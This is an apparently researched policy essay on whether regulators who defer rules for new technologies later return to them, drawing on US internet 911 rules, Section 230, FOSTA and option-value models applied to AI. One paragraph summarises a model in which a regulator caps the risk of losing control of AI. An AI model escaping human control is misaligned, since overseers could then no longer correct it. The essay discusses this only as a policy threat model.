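# The track record of wait-and-see regulation of fast-moving technologies

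## What counts as a wait-and-see decision, and how to score one

Wait-and-see regulation is the practice of holding back binding rules for a new technology until regulators know more about its effects. Legislatures and agencies in the United States and Europe have taken this approach to websites, financial derivatives, genetic tests, e-cigarettes and drones, and since 2023 several governments have taken it to artificial intelligence. Supporters argue that early rules rest on guesses and can stifle useful products. Opponents doubt that regulators will ever revisit the question as promised. Past cases can settle part of this disagreement, because it is on record whether and when each regulator that waited later issued a rule. The results matter for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because governments now face the same choice about it.

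In 2016 the US Department of Commerce asked for advice on the Internet of Things, meaning everyday devices with a network connection. Privacy advocates wanted legal requirements, but IBM answered, "Wait and see." In *Future-Proofing Law*, Chander (2017) connects IBM's answer with the "procrastination principle". The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain describes this principle as assuming that someone can solve most of a network's problems later.

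### Deferral, neglect and slow drafting

A deferral is a deliberate, stated decision by a legislature or agency not to make binding rules yet. The decision must appear in a statute, an official notice or a published policy, because otherwise nobody could date it or tell it from neglect. When delivery robots reached American pavements, few cities or states had anticipated them, according to Chander. The gap in those places' traffic codes was neglect, because nobody had considered the matter and chosen to wait.

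Counting only deferrals that an agency has stated publicly leaves out many wait-and-see decisions. Agencies seldom publish their reasons for leaving a subject alone, and the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules, omits such choices, as The Regulatory Review's *How Should We Judge Agencies’ Decisions “Not to Decide?”* points out. The stated deferrals are probably more likely to lead to a later rule, since critics can hold an agency to a public statement of "not yet".

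Slow drafting is also different, because the agency has decided to regulate but has not finished. Some of that time is unavoidable. When drafting takes too long, the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) lists ways to speed it up, chiefly lawsuits by the people affected, but also letters from members of Congress, committee hearings and threats to the agency's budget. A fair record separates years spent drafting from years in which the agency had chosen not to start.

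### Five ways to defer

Deferrals usually take one of five forms:

- A moratorium on rulemaking, a law that forbids an agency to write rules for a set time. Since 2004 Congress has barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing most safety rules for the passengers of private spacecraft.
- Enforcement discretion, an agency's choice not to apply a law that it says it could apply. For decades the Food and Drug Administration took this line on tests that a laboratory designs for its own use.
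- Voluntary guidance. In 2017 the US road-safety agency gave makers of self-driving cars recommendations in place of requirements.
- Refusal of a petition for a rule. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned down a request to limit greenhouse gases from new cars.
- A statutory exemption or immunity. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users post.

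These forms differ mainly in who can end the wait. An agency can withdraw its own enforcement discretion or replace its guidance with a rule at any time. A moratorium lasts until it expires or the legislature ends it early. An immunity usually has no end date, so it gradually becomes permanent unless someone gathers the votes to repeal it.

### The default while waiting

Delaying a rule can leave a technology free to grow or prevent its use, depending on existing law. Websites could spread without new rules because nobody needed a licence to open one. Commercial drones stayed grounded while new rules were absent, because aviation law forbade them to fly without the FAA's permission. The default while waiting is whether the law allows or forbids the activity until the regulator acts.

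Self-steering cars and delivery robots started from different legal positions. In 2015 Tesla offered its customers self-steering as a $2,500 download. The federal government required no prior approval for automated driving features, Chander notes, and the release surprised its regulators. Only New York had a law requiring drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. For delivery robots, some local laws already made it illegal to run machines on the pavement. Starship Technologies, which makes the robots, lobbied legislatures for permission, and in 2017 five states passed laws granting it.

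Whether the law forbids or allows an activity by default largely determines who wants the wait to end. Where the law forbids it, the company with a product to sell asks for a rule and tends to know exactly which rule it wants. Starship's robot, for example, weighed about 40 pounds. One Wisconsin legislator doubled that figure to arrive at a limit of 80 pounds, and four of the five state laws set limits that shut out a heavier rival. Where the law allows the activity, the company gains from every year of delay, and the pressure has to come from people who have suffered harm or fear it. If governments quickly revisit a forbidden activity, that is weak evidence that they will quickly revisit an allowed one.

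### Why the right moment is hard to find

The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the best-known statement of the problem. Early in the life of a technology, its effects are too uncertain to guide a rule. Later the effects are plain, but by then people and institutions have adapted to the technology and resist change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats this Collingridge dilemma as a real tension but not an iron law. It cites air pollution, nuclear power and civil aviation as fields where control did catch up. The machines that polluted the air were new, but the pollutants were familiar. In nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers built several layers of precaution into a small number of closely watched systems. The article finds control harder where the cause of harm is new, where the risk depends on how people respond, or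 where the technology is a broad and poorly defined capability.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law. Legislatures deadlock, and agencies and courts take years to write a rule or decide a case, while products change within months. As a result, some activities fall under rules written for older technologies, and others under no rules. This matters for measuring delays because waits of the same length have different effects on different technologies. Five years is a short time in the life of a power station but spans several generations of a software product.

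Entrenchment is the growth of users, investment and political influence around a technology, which makes later rules harder to adopt. It explains why control becomes difficult in the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma. But growth can also make rules easier to adopt. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that as the number of cars and factories rises, it becomes easier to persuade people that the damage warrants a rule, and inventors have had time to show that the remedy is affordable. Advocates of control often lose at first and win later. This is reassuring only if society can repair the harm afterward, a condition the article includes.

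### When an American agency may say "not now"

US law gives agencies a good deal of room to postpone decisions. In *The Law of “Not Now”*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2014) argue that agencies have this room because none has the staff to do everything within its powers, so each must set priorities. They also argue that an agency deciding what to put off may consider matters it could not lawfully consider when writing the rule itself, such as the President's preferences, effects on employment or a bill pending in Congress.

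They set three limits. An agency may not ignore a statutory deadline, though they allow some leeway where it cannot meet the date and still reason its decision through properly. It may not evade a statute that requires a determination simply because it disagrees with the policy. And it may not abdicate, which it does if it postpones a subject so often that the statute has no practical effect. The ban on abdication comes closest to addressing the fear that "not yet" means "never", but it is hard for a court to enforce because there is no particular year at which delay becomes unlawful.

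The limiting case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in the agency's judgment, contributes to air pollution reasonably likely to endanger health or welfare. Private organisations petitioned for standards on greenhouse gases. The EPA refused, saying that it lacked the power to set them and that, even if it had the power, acting "at this time" would be unwise. It argued that the causal link to warming was not certain, that voluntary programmes already existed, and that a rule might weaken the President's position in negotiations abroad.

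The Court found the refusal unlawful by five votes to four. It held that greenhouse gases fitted the statute's definition of a pollutant, and that the EPA's diplomatic and policy reasons had nothing to do with the question Congress had put to the agency. A preference for waiting because of "some residual uncertainty" was also irrelevant. Uncertainty could justify holding off only if it was so deep that the agency could form no reasoned judgment, and the agency had to say so. The Court ordered the EPA to give reasons that came from the statute, but did not order it to issue a rule.

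Justice Scalia (2007) objected in dissent that this left profound scientific uncertainty as the only acceptable reason for delay, a limit with no basis in the statute's text. Sunstein and Vermeule also see a difficulty, because agencies routinely put off decisions for lack of money or for political reasons. The ruling is in tension with *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the same court presumed that judges may not review an agency's choice not to enforce. In practice, an agency that wants to wait is legally safer if it quietly declines to enforce than if it denies a petition and gives its reasons. These limits bind only agencies working under a statute, and Congress may put off a subject for as long as it likes.

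### The case record and its two clocks

A case record lists the same entries for every deferral: its date and stated reason, the default while waiting, the trigger, the years to reopening, the years to return, and the status in December 2026. A reopening is the first formal step back to the question, such as a proposed rule or a bill that passes one chamber. The trigger is the event that made the regulator reopen the question, such as a disaster, a court order, a legal deadline or industry demand. A return is the first binding rule or law on the matter. Both periods start on the date of the deferral, and the years to return end when the regulator adopts the rule, even if companies have longer to comply. The time between reopening and return is the time that drafting and opposition took.

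Any collection of such records is biased toward the cases people remember. A deferral that ended in a scandal gets hearings, books and a place in law courses, while one that ended in nothing, because the product failed or the harm never came, is forgotten. Scandals also produce laws, so a list of famous cases is likely to overstate both the damage that waiting does and how often regulators return to the issue. A study can correct for this by collecting deferrals from regulators' own announcements before checking how each one turned out.

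Leaving out unfinished cases makes waits look shorter than they are. An open case is a deferral with no return by December 2026, so only its minimum wait is known. Suppose that regulators made ten deferrals in December 2016, that four ended in a rule after three years each, and that six are still open after ten. The finished cases waited an average of three years, but most of the ten have already waited a decade. A better measure divides the number of returns by the total years that all the cases spent waiting: 4 ÷ (4 × 3 + 6 × 10) = 4 ÷ 72, or about a 5.6 percent chance of return per year. Without the open cases, the result would be 4 ÷ 12, or 33 percent. The better measure still assumes that the chance of return is constant over time, which entrenchment gives some reason to doubt.

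### A scored case: emergency calls over the internet

Internet telephony carries a voice call as data over a broadband line. In the United States, a call to 911, the emergency number, normally goes to a local call centre along with the caller's number and location. An internet phone can work from any broadband connection, so its provider often could not tell where the caller was.

On 12 February 2004 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened a broad inquiry into internet-based services. *IP-Enabled Services* (2004) invited public comment and made light regulation the starting point for any later rules. The FCC explained in an accompanying statement that competition would meet the public's needs faster than regulators could. The phrase "light regulatory touch" comes from *Statement of Commissioner Kevin J. Martin*. The chairman, Michael Powell, went further and wanted the industry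 to "evolve in a regulation-free zone", as InternetNews reported in *Powell Backs Regulation-Free Internet*. Emergency calls were an exception from the start, as the FCC asked in the same notice whether 911 rules should extend to internet telephony. Meanwhile, companies could keep selling the service without working 911 access.

The FCC adopted a binding rule fifteen months later, on 19 May 2005. Its *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005) cited "recent incidents involving problems with 911 access" and called the threat to public safety too great for further delay. Any internet phone service that could exchange calls with the ordinary network had to send every 911 call over the dedicated emergency network, with a call-back number and the customer's registered address. Customers could not opt out. The rules took effect on 29 July, according to the FCC's *OMB Grants Emergency Approval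 of New VoIP E911 Rules* (2005), and providers had until 28 November to start sending 911 calls this way. The FCC refused the Small Business Administration's request for a pause to study the burden on small firms. It also acted without deciding whether internet telephony was legally a telecommunications service, the question that had held up regulation for years.

The record starts the clocks in 2004 and lists 1998 as an alternative. In 1998 the FCC told Congress that it would settle the legal status of internet telephony in later proceedings, but that report dealt with the general status of the services, not specifically with emergency calls. The failed calls explain the return but not the reopening, which came before them. When the FCC opened the inquiry, it had several company petitions for a ruling before it, and states had begun to regulate in different ways.

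The FCC acted quickly largely because the harm was familiar. It had been extending 911 duties to new technologies since 1996 and had little to learn about why callers need to reach emergency services. Parts built for mobile phones could also serve internet calls.

| Entry | Emergency calls over internet telephony, United States |
|---|---|
| Deferral and stated reason | 12 February 2004; competition would serve the public faster than rules |
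| Default while waiting | Allowed |
| Trigger | Company petitions and diverging state rules for the reopening; failed 911 calls for the return |
| Years to reopening | 0, in the same notice (about 6 from the 1998 report) |
| Years to return | 1.3 (about 7 from the 1998 report) |
| Status in December 2026 | Returned; providers still have 911 duties |

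## Models of when waiting pays

The FCC could write its 911 rule within fifteen months partly because it had little left to learn. The timing is harder to choose when a regulator has a lot to learn, and economists analyse that choice with tools from the theory of investment. Robert Pindyck observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that firms cannot recover the money they put into most investments, but can delay spending it until they know more. Many rules also impose costs that cannot be recovered, and can be delayed until the regulator knows more.

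### The option to decide later

To follow a rule, companies buy equipment, hire compliance staff and redesign products. Much of what they spend is gone for good even if the legislature later repeals the rule. At the start nobody can be sure the rule will do more good than harm, but evidence will accumulate. A regulator that adopts the rule today gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and economists count that loss as a cost of acting now.

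Suppose a rule will turn out to be worth either 10 or minus 10 to society, with equal probability. Its average worth today is 0, so adopting it and never adopting it look equally good. A regulator that loses nothing by waiting to learn the rule's worth adopts it only in the good case. The result is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. The option value is the average result of choosing after learning minus the best average result of choosing before, which here is 5 − 0 = 5. In symbols it is E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0), where X is the worth of the rule and E means the average over everything that might happen.

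In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) proves that this quantity is never negative. Fisher also explains that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. If either condition fails, the 5 in the example falls to zero.

In finance, a real option is the right, but not the duty, to take a business step later. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies the idea to AI bills. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a "regulatory real option" because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve, and that any assessment of a new rule should include the value of this flexibility. On this view, waiting is often the best response when technology changes faster than the law. Rinehart adds that waiting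 does not leave AI ungoverned, because the federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, along with consumer protection law, product recalls and discrimination cases. Rinehart acknowledges that companies dislike not knowing what the law will be, but argues that poorly designed state laws could leave everyone worse off.

Rinehart doesn't estimate how likely regulators are to use the option, though the theory needs such an estimate. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, repeats Adner and Levinthal's 2004 warning that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to act, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful decision later on. A firm can usually exercise an option by signing a contract, but a regulator has to get a rule through hearings, lawsuits and sometimes a legislature.

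### Irreversible harm turns the argument around

The same formula can favour early restraint. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses decisions such as whether to develop a tract of wild land, as does work from the same year by the French economist Claude Henry. In the basic two-period version, development is permanent and its future benefits are uncertain until the second period begins. An owner who preserves the land at first can still develop it once the benefits are known. The possibility of learning therefore favours preservation, even for an owner who is not averse to risk.

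"Wait and see" can resemble either preserving the land or developing it, depending on what the law allows in the meantime. Where the law forbids an activity, as it did with commercial drones, some business is lost during the delay but there is no lasting damage. Where the law allows it, development goes ahead while the rule is put off. Rinehart argues for avoiding rules that society cannot undo, whereas the environmental argument is about avoiding irreversible harm.

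A positive option value does not by itself justify waiting, because delay also has drawbacks. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two option values that Fisher had treated as equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's option value measures what learning is worth if society preserves a piece of land, while the option value from investment theory measures the net value of preserving it.

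Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, includes both kinds of irreversibility in one calculation. A policy costing $2 billion, none of it recoverable, would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Only 2 percent of the accumulated pollutant decays each year, and each ton does $20 of harm a year. In ten years society will learn whether the annual harm per ton from then on is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis puts the net benefit of adopting the policy now at $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years, and adopting it only if the harm turns out to be high, is worth $87 million more, because the chance of avoiding a $2 billion mistake slightly outweighs the harm from the extra pollution.

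Modest changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If only 1 percent of the stock decays each year, so that the damage lasts longer, adopting now is better by $162 million. It is also better, by $98 million, if society can recover 90 percent of the policy's cost on repeal. More uncertainty favors waiting. If the two possible harms are $0 and $40, waiting is better by $506 million, because the policy is wasted if the harm turns out to be $0. Pindyck also lets the regulator choose how far to cut emissions. Waiting is then better if the first ton costs $4,000 to remove, but if it costs $1,000, cutting emissions by about 60 percent at once is better.

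These results favour early rules that are cheap or easy to reverse. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, helps only to the extent that the rule's costs are running costs such as staff and testing. Companies cannot recover money they have already spent redesigning a product to comply.

Economists disagree about whether irreversible harm or the irreversible costs of regulation usually weigh more. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, holds that a policy's sunk costs and political inflexibility often outweigh the permanence of environmental damage. On climate change, the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) contradicts earlier studies, finding that with realistic figures the lasting damage typically matters more, which supports an early carbon tax. For a new technology,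 the answer depends on how long its harms last and how much of a rule's cost society could recover.

### Slow adoption of a technology that might go wrong

The best-known application to AI is *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024). In its model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some probability of a "disaster", meaning that the new technology proves to have many harmful uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability.

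Society learns simply by watching, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If the probability starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. Sectors with little potential for harm should therefore switch first and the dangerous ones last.

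With those figures, damages of one to five times a sector's output, and even odds that a sector can switch back, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and in almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster progress justifies slower adoption because the possible damage grows along with the capability, and because a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

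The long delays depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The model works only if growth stays below the rate at which society discounts the future, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4 percent. The best level of adoption falls to zero as growth approaches that rate, and the 3.8 percent case is just below it. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that where damages are smaller than the sector's output, faster progress justifies faster rather than slower adoption.

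Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the harm. Sector-specific taxes could correct this. A policy that Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox could partly correct it too, by letting low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt while the regulator keeps the technology out of high-risk ones until a set date. The model therefore supports delaying adoption through early restrictions that loosen as evidence accumulates, but it does not support delaying the restrictions themselves.

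### If use is the teacher

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, instead assumes learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through real use. Faster adoption is then generally better because it brings the benefits forward and exposes problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if adoption can be reversed. Misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real deployment, according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. Gans's argument is strong for harms like these, which appear gradually and can be partly corrected, but weak for a harm so large that nobody could use the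 lesson afterwards.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back, and it cares less than society does about the downside or gains more from the upside. The policy that performs best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the technology may grow that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator does not penalize the firm for staying below the cap, because a firm that goes slower may be keeping its options open in case of bad news, which benefits society too. The result holds even if the firm knows more than the regulator.

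Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would still want to follow it later even if it had not bound itself in advance. This answers the worry that a regulator will lose its reasons to act, but not the worry that it will lose the power to act. They also say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since further scaling taught the world a great deal without causing significant harm.

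Waiting can also give people time to build protection. A slowdown, like a deferral, helps only through what people learn or build during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to limit how far development falls behind full speed. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model without protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. This takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to the research. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may run 12 months late, which leaves 30 months in total, so the regulator can keep both promises only if research is at least 57 percent as productive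 as the scenario assumes. The figures are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements.

### The chance that makes waiting worthwhile

A small example can show how much the argument for waiting depends on the regulator acting later. In it, a rule costs 10 and prevents all harm from a technology. Without the rule, the harm is 40 with probability 0.3 and zero otherwise. Acting now costs 10 in either case.

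A regulator that waits learns whether the technology is harmful after a quarter of any harm has happened, and saves a quarter of the rule's cost. If the technology is harmless, waiting costs nothing. If it is harmful and the regulator then acts, society bears 10 in harm and 7.5 for the rest of the rule, or 17.5 in all. If the regulator fails to act, society bears the full 40. Let r be the chance that the regulator acts if it finds harm. Since the chance that the technology is harmful is 0.3, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × (40 − 22.5r), or 12 − 6.75r. This is less than the cost of regulating at once, which is 10, only if r is above about 30 percent.

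The break-even chance rises steeply with the size of the harm:

| Harm if the technology is harmful | Cost of waiting if the regulator always acts | Cost of waiting if it never acts | Waiting beats acting now (cost 10) if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 (waiting always wins) |
| 40 | 5.25 | 12 | 30% |
| 60 | 6.75 | 18 | 71% |
| 80 | 8.25 | 24 | 89% |
| 100 | 9.75 | 30 | 99% |
| 120 | 11.25 | 36 | Acting now always wins |

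Below a harm of about 33, the regulator's reliability does not matter, because the rule costs more than the harm it would prevent on average. Rinehart's point about existing law applies here, because if current law already prevents half of a harm of 40, the remaining 20 is too small to justify the rule now, even if the regulator never returns. Above about 103, acting now is better even if the regulator is certain to return. Between those levels, the better choice depends on the chance that the regulator returns. The option to act later has value only if the regulator uses it, so the theory needs the rate at which regulators have returned in the past.

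Pindyck's pollution example has the same weakness. It assumes that the regulator will certainly adopt the policy in ten years if the harm proves high. If the regulator did not, society would lose a further $1.75 billion at that date, since the later emissions would do $3.75 billion of harm and the policy costs $2 billion. Waiting has an $87 million advantage if adoption is certain, but the advantage disappears if the chance of adoption falls below about 85 percent.

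Whether waiting pays also depends on how quickly the regulator acts. Suppose the regulator in the small example acts only after half the harm has happened, but saves half the rule's cost. For a harm of 40, the break-even chance that the regulator acts rises from 30 to 44 percent. For a harm of 80, waiting loses even if the regulator is certain to act, because it costs 13.5 on average.

Historical return rates need some adjustment before they can be used as r. A yearly rate has to be converted to a chance over the whole period. The 5.6 percent a year in the earlier illustration amounts to 25 percent over five years and 44 percent over ten. The r in the example is the chance of action once harm is evident, but a rate across all deferrals includes technologies that proved harmless and needed no rule, so it may understate r. Counting returns that an industry requested to get permission to operate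 biases the estimate upward.

### Why the chance may fall during the wait

The example treats r as fixed, but entrenchment can lower it. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes a race between policymakers who are learning about a technology and an industry that is gaining political power. Callander accepts Gans's premise that society learns about harms through use, but argues that the growth producing this evidence also gives the industry money, jobs and public sympathy, which it can use to block a rule. This is a political version of the Collingridge dilemma. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, since it became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle. The argument is theoretical and does not estimate how fast r falls. A visible disaster could also raise r for a while.

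Late rules may work less well even if regulators adopt them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which border closures do the most good before anyone has complete information and little once the disease has spread. In the example, acting late would then prevent less than the remaining three quarters of the harm, which raises the break-even chance again.

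The models also tend to assume that the regulator will learn whether the technology is harmful. Companies that develop AI may know more than regulators about its harms. Callander reports work with Li in which a policymaker struggles to get that knowledge from firms because they hope to profit, and struggles more as competition among them increases. If the regulator has only a chance q of learning that the technology is harmful, and does nothing unless it learns, q times r has to exceed the break-even point. A 50 percent chance of learning and a 50 percent chance of acting give 25 percent, which is too low for a harm of 40.

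A regulator can also spend money to raise r. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, share Rinehart's doubts about early rules, which they consider hard to change. But they argue that governments should prepare to regulate by hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers, because all of this takes years. In the example, if preparation turns an even chance of acting into a certainty, it saves 3.4 when the harm is 40, a third of what the rule itself costs. When the harm is 80, it saves 7.9 and makes waiting better than acting now. Staff and testing mainly improve an agency's ability to act. Callander is concerned with whether politicians will let it act, and one of his remedies is for the legislature to give an agency clear authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to resist.

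## Internet liability in the United States and Europe

Internet law provides two long-running examples of whether regulators who wait later act. The United States in 1996 and the European Union in 2000 protected online services from most liability for what their users post, when few people could guess what those services would become. Each took about two decades to revise its rules. The United States then made a narrow exception, and the European Union rebuilt its whole system.

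### Two rulings that made moderation risky

Under American defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for any defamatory material it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the material was defamatory. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe as the distributor of a gossip newsletter. Another company wrote and uploaded the newsletter, and CompuServe did not review it first.

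Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court treated a rival service as a publisher. An anonymous user of Prodigy's financial message board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud. Prodigy marketed itself to families, screened posts for offensive words and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. The court held that this editorial control made Prodigy responsible for defamatory posts it missed.

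A service that removed nothing was now legally safer than one that tried to remove objectionable posts. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote an amendment to reverse that result, and the House adopted it on 4 August 1995 by 420 votes to 4. It became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996.

### An immunity as well as a postponement

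Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects services from liability for removing material in good faith, even material that the Constitution protects. A company can still be held liable for content it helped to create. Federal criminal law, intellectual property law and communications privacy law continue to apply, but state law applies only where it is consistent with Section 230.

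Congress also wrote into the law that internet services had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation" and that its policy was to keep the market for them "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". An early draft would have stopped the FCC from regulating the internet, according to Masnick in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt. Negotiators dropped that ban and instead strengthened the protection against lawsuits by adding that no one may bring a claim under an inconsistent state law.

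Congress postponed new rules and also took away a remedy that people already had, so this case does not fit Rinehart's argument that waiting leaves existing law in force. Congress set no expiry date for the immunity, gave no agency the job of reviewing it and arranged for nobody to collect evidence on its effects. A 2025 press release from Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's office, *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act*, calls it "legislative malpractice" to grant such broad authority without a sunset clause.

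The courts soon made the immunity wider than its text required. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received many abusive calls, including death threats. AOL removed the first advertisement, but others followed, and Zeran sued the company for reacting too slowly and refusing to post a retraction.

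Zeran argued that Section 230 ruled out only a publisher's liability, so AOL could still be liable as a distributor that knew about the posts. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that a distributor's liability is one kind of publisher's liability. It reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create legal risk, a service would delete whatever anyone complained about. Other federal appeals courts adopted this reading. An American platform was therefore not liable for a defamatory post, even if it knew the post was defamatory and left it up.

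### The 1997 Framework

The clearest statement of wait-and-see was *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton White House prepared with the help of eighteen federal agencies and published on 1 July 1997. It told governments that knowing "when not to act" was at least as important as knowing when to act. It argued that business models had to change quickly to keep up with the technology, so rules were likely to be out of date by the time legislatures enacted them. According to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), the President instructed department and agency heads to follow the framework's principles, the first of which was that the private sector must lead.

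The Framework recommended deferring regulation of electronic payments because the technology was changing too fast for policy that was "both timely and appropriate". For the time being, it said, regulators should watch the experiments case by case. It acknowledged that government might have to protect consumers and the soundness of payment systems in the longer term, but it named no date or event that would prompt regulators to reconsider.

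The Framework was more careful about timing on tariffs. It urged countries to agree quickly that the internet should be free of tariffs, before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs". The White House applied this entrenchment argument to tariffs but not to the internet companies that its own policy would help to grow.

The Framework covered so many subjects that no single measure of delay fits it. Congress returned to one of them within sixteen months, passing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act on 21 October 1998. The same package temporarily banned taxes on internet access and amended Section 230 to require internet providers to tell customers that parental-control software existed. This requirement was binding and came 2.7 years after the deferral, but it left the immunity unchanged. The case record below scores only liability for users' posts, so it does not count the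 requirement as a return.

### The 2018 exception

Congress first narrowed Section 230 immunity because of Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried many of the country's prostitution ads, some of them offering children. Three young women sued the company because traffickers had advertised them on the site when they were minors. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston ruled that Section 230 barred the suit and said only Congress could change that result. In January 2017 a Senate investigation reported that Backpage had edited ads to remove words suggesting that the person advertised was a child, then published them.

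The House passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, on 27 February 2018, the Senate followed in March, and it became law on 11 April. FOSTA removed Section 230 as a defence to federal civil suits by trafficking victims where the underlying conduct breaks the federal trafficking law, and to state prosecutions for equivalent crimes. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. Congress applied the Section 230 amendment to past conduct as well, and presented it as a clarification by declaring that Section 230 was "never intended" to protect such sites.

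The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal charge in only one case since 2018. Nobody had yet won restitution or damages under the related provisions. The law was new, and prosecutors told the auditors that they had succeeded with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering. They had seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law. The auditors also found that sites had moved abroad, which made evidence harder to gather.

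Civil suits also had little success at first. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in a case against Reddit that victims must show that the website's own conduct broke the trafficking law, which few can do. Other sites reacted to FOSTA immediately. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements two days after the Senate vote, and sex workers said that they had lost their means of screening clients. FOSTA counts as a return under the case record's definition, so it would raise a regulator's return rate. But it was a poor use of the option to act on better information, because it added little to prosecutors' existing powers and took a service away from some lawful users.

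### Congress since then

Congress returned to platform liability for a second time with the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that do not. The act leaves the wording of Section 230 unchanged, but it attaches a legal consequence to a victim's notice, which the court in *Zeran* had refused to do.

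The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), sponsored by five Republicans and five Democrats, would end the immunity two years after enactment. The delay is meant to force Congress to write a replacement, so the bill would set a deadline for a decision that Congress has put off indefinitely. By mid-2026 the bill had gone no further than referral to a committee, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546*.

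Narrower bills have come closer to becoming law. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill that would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms. In November 2026 the Senate's annual defence bill included it in a package of amendments, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. The Senate had passed another bill in January that would give people a right to sue over sexual deepfakes, but the House had not taken it up. House legislation has also stalled in the Senate. In June the House passed a package on children's safety and privacy, which Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* describes as facing opposition from key senators. A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, on addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation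 Clears Panel*. Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Judges and juries

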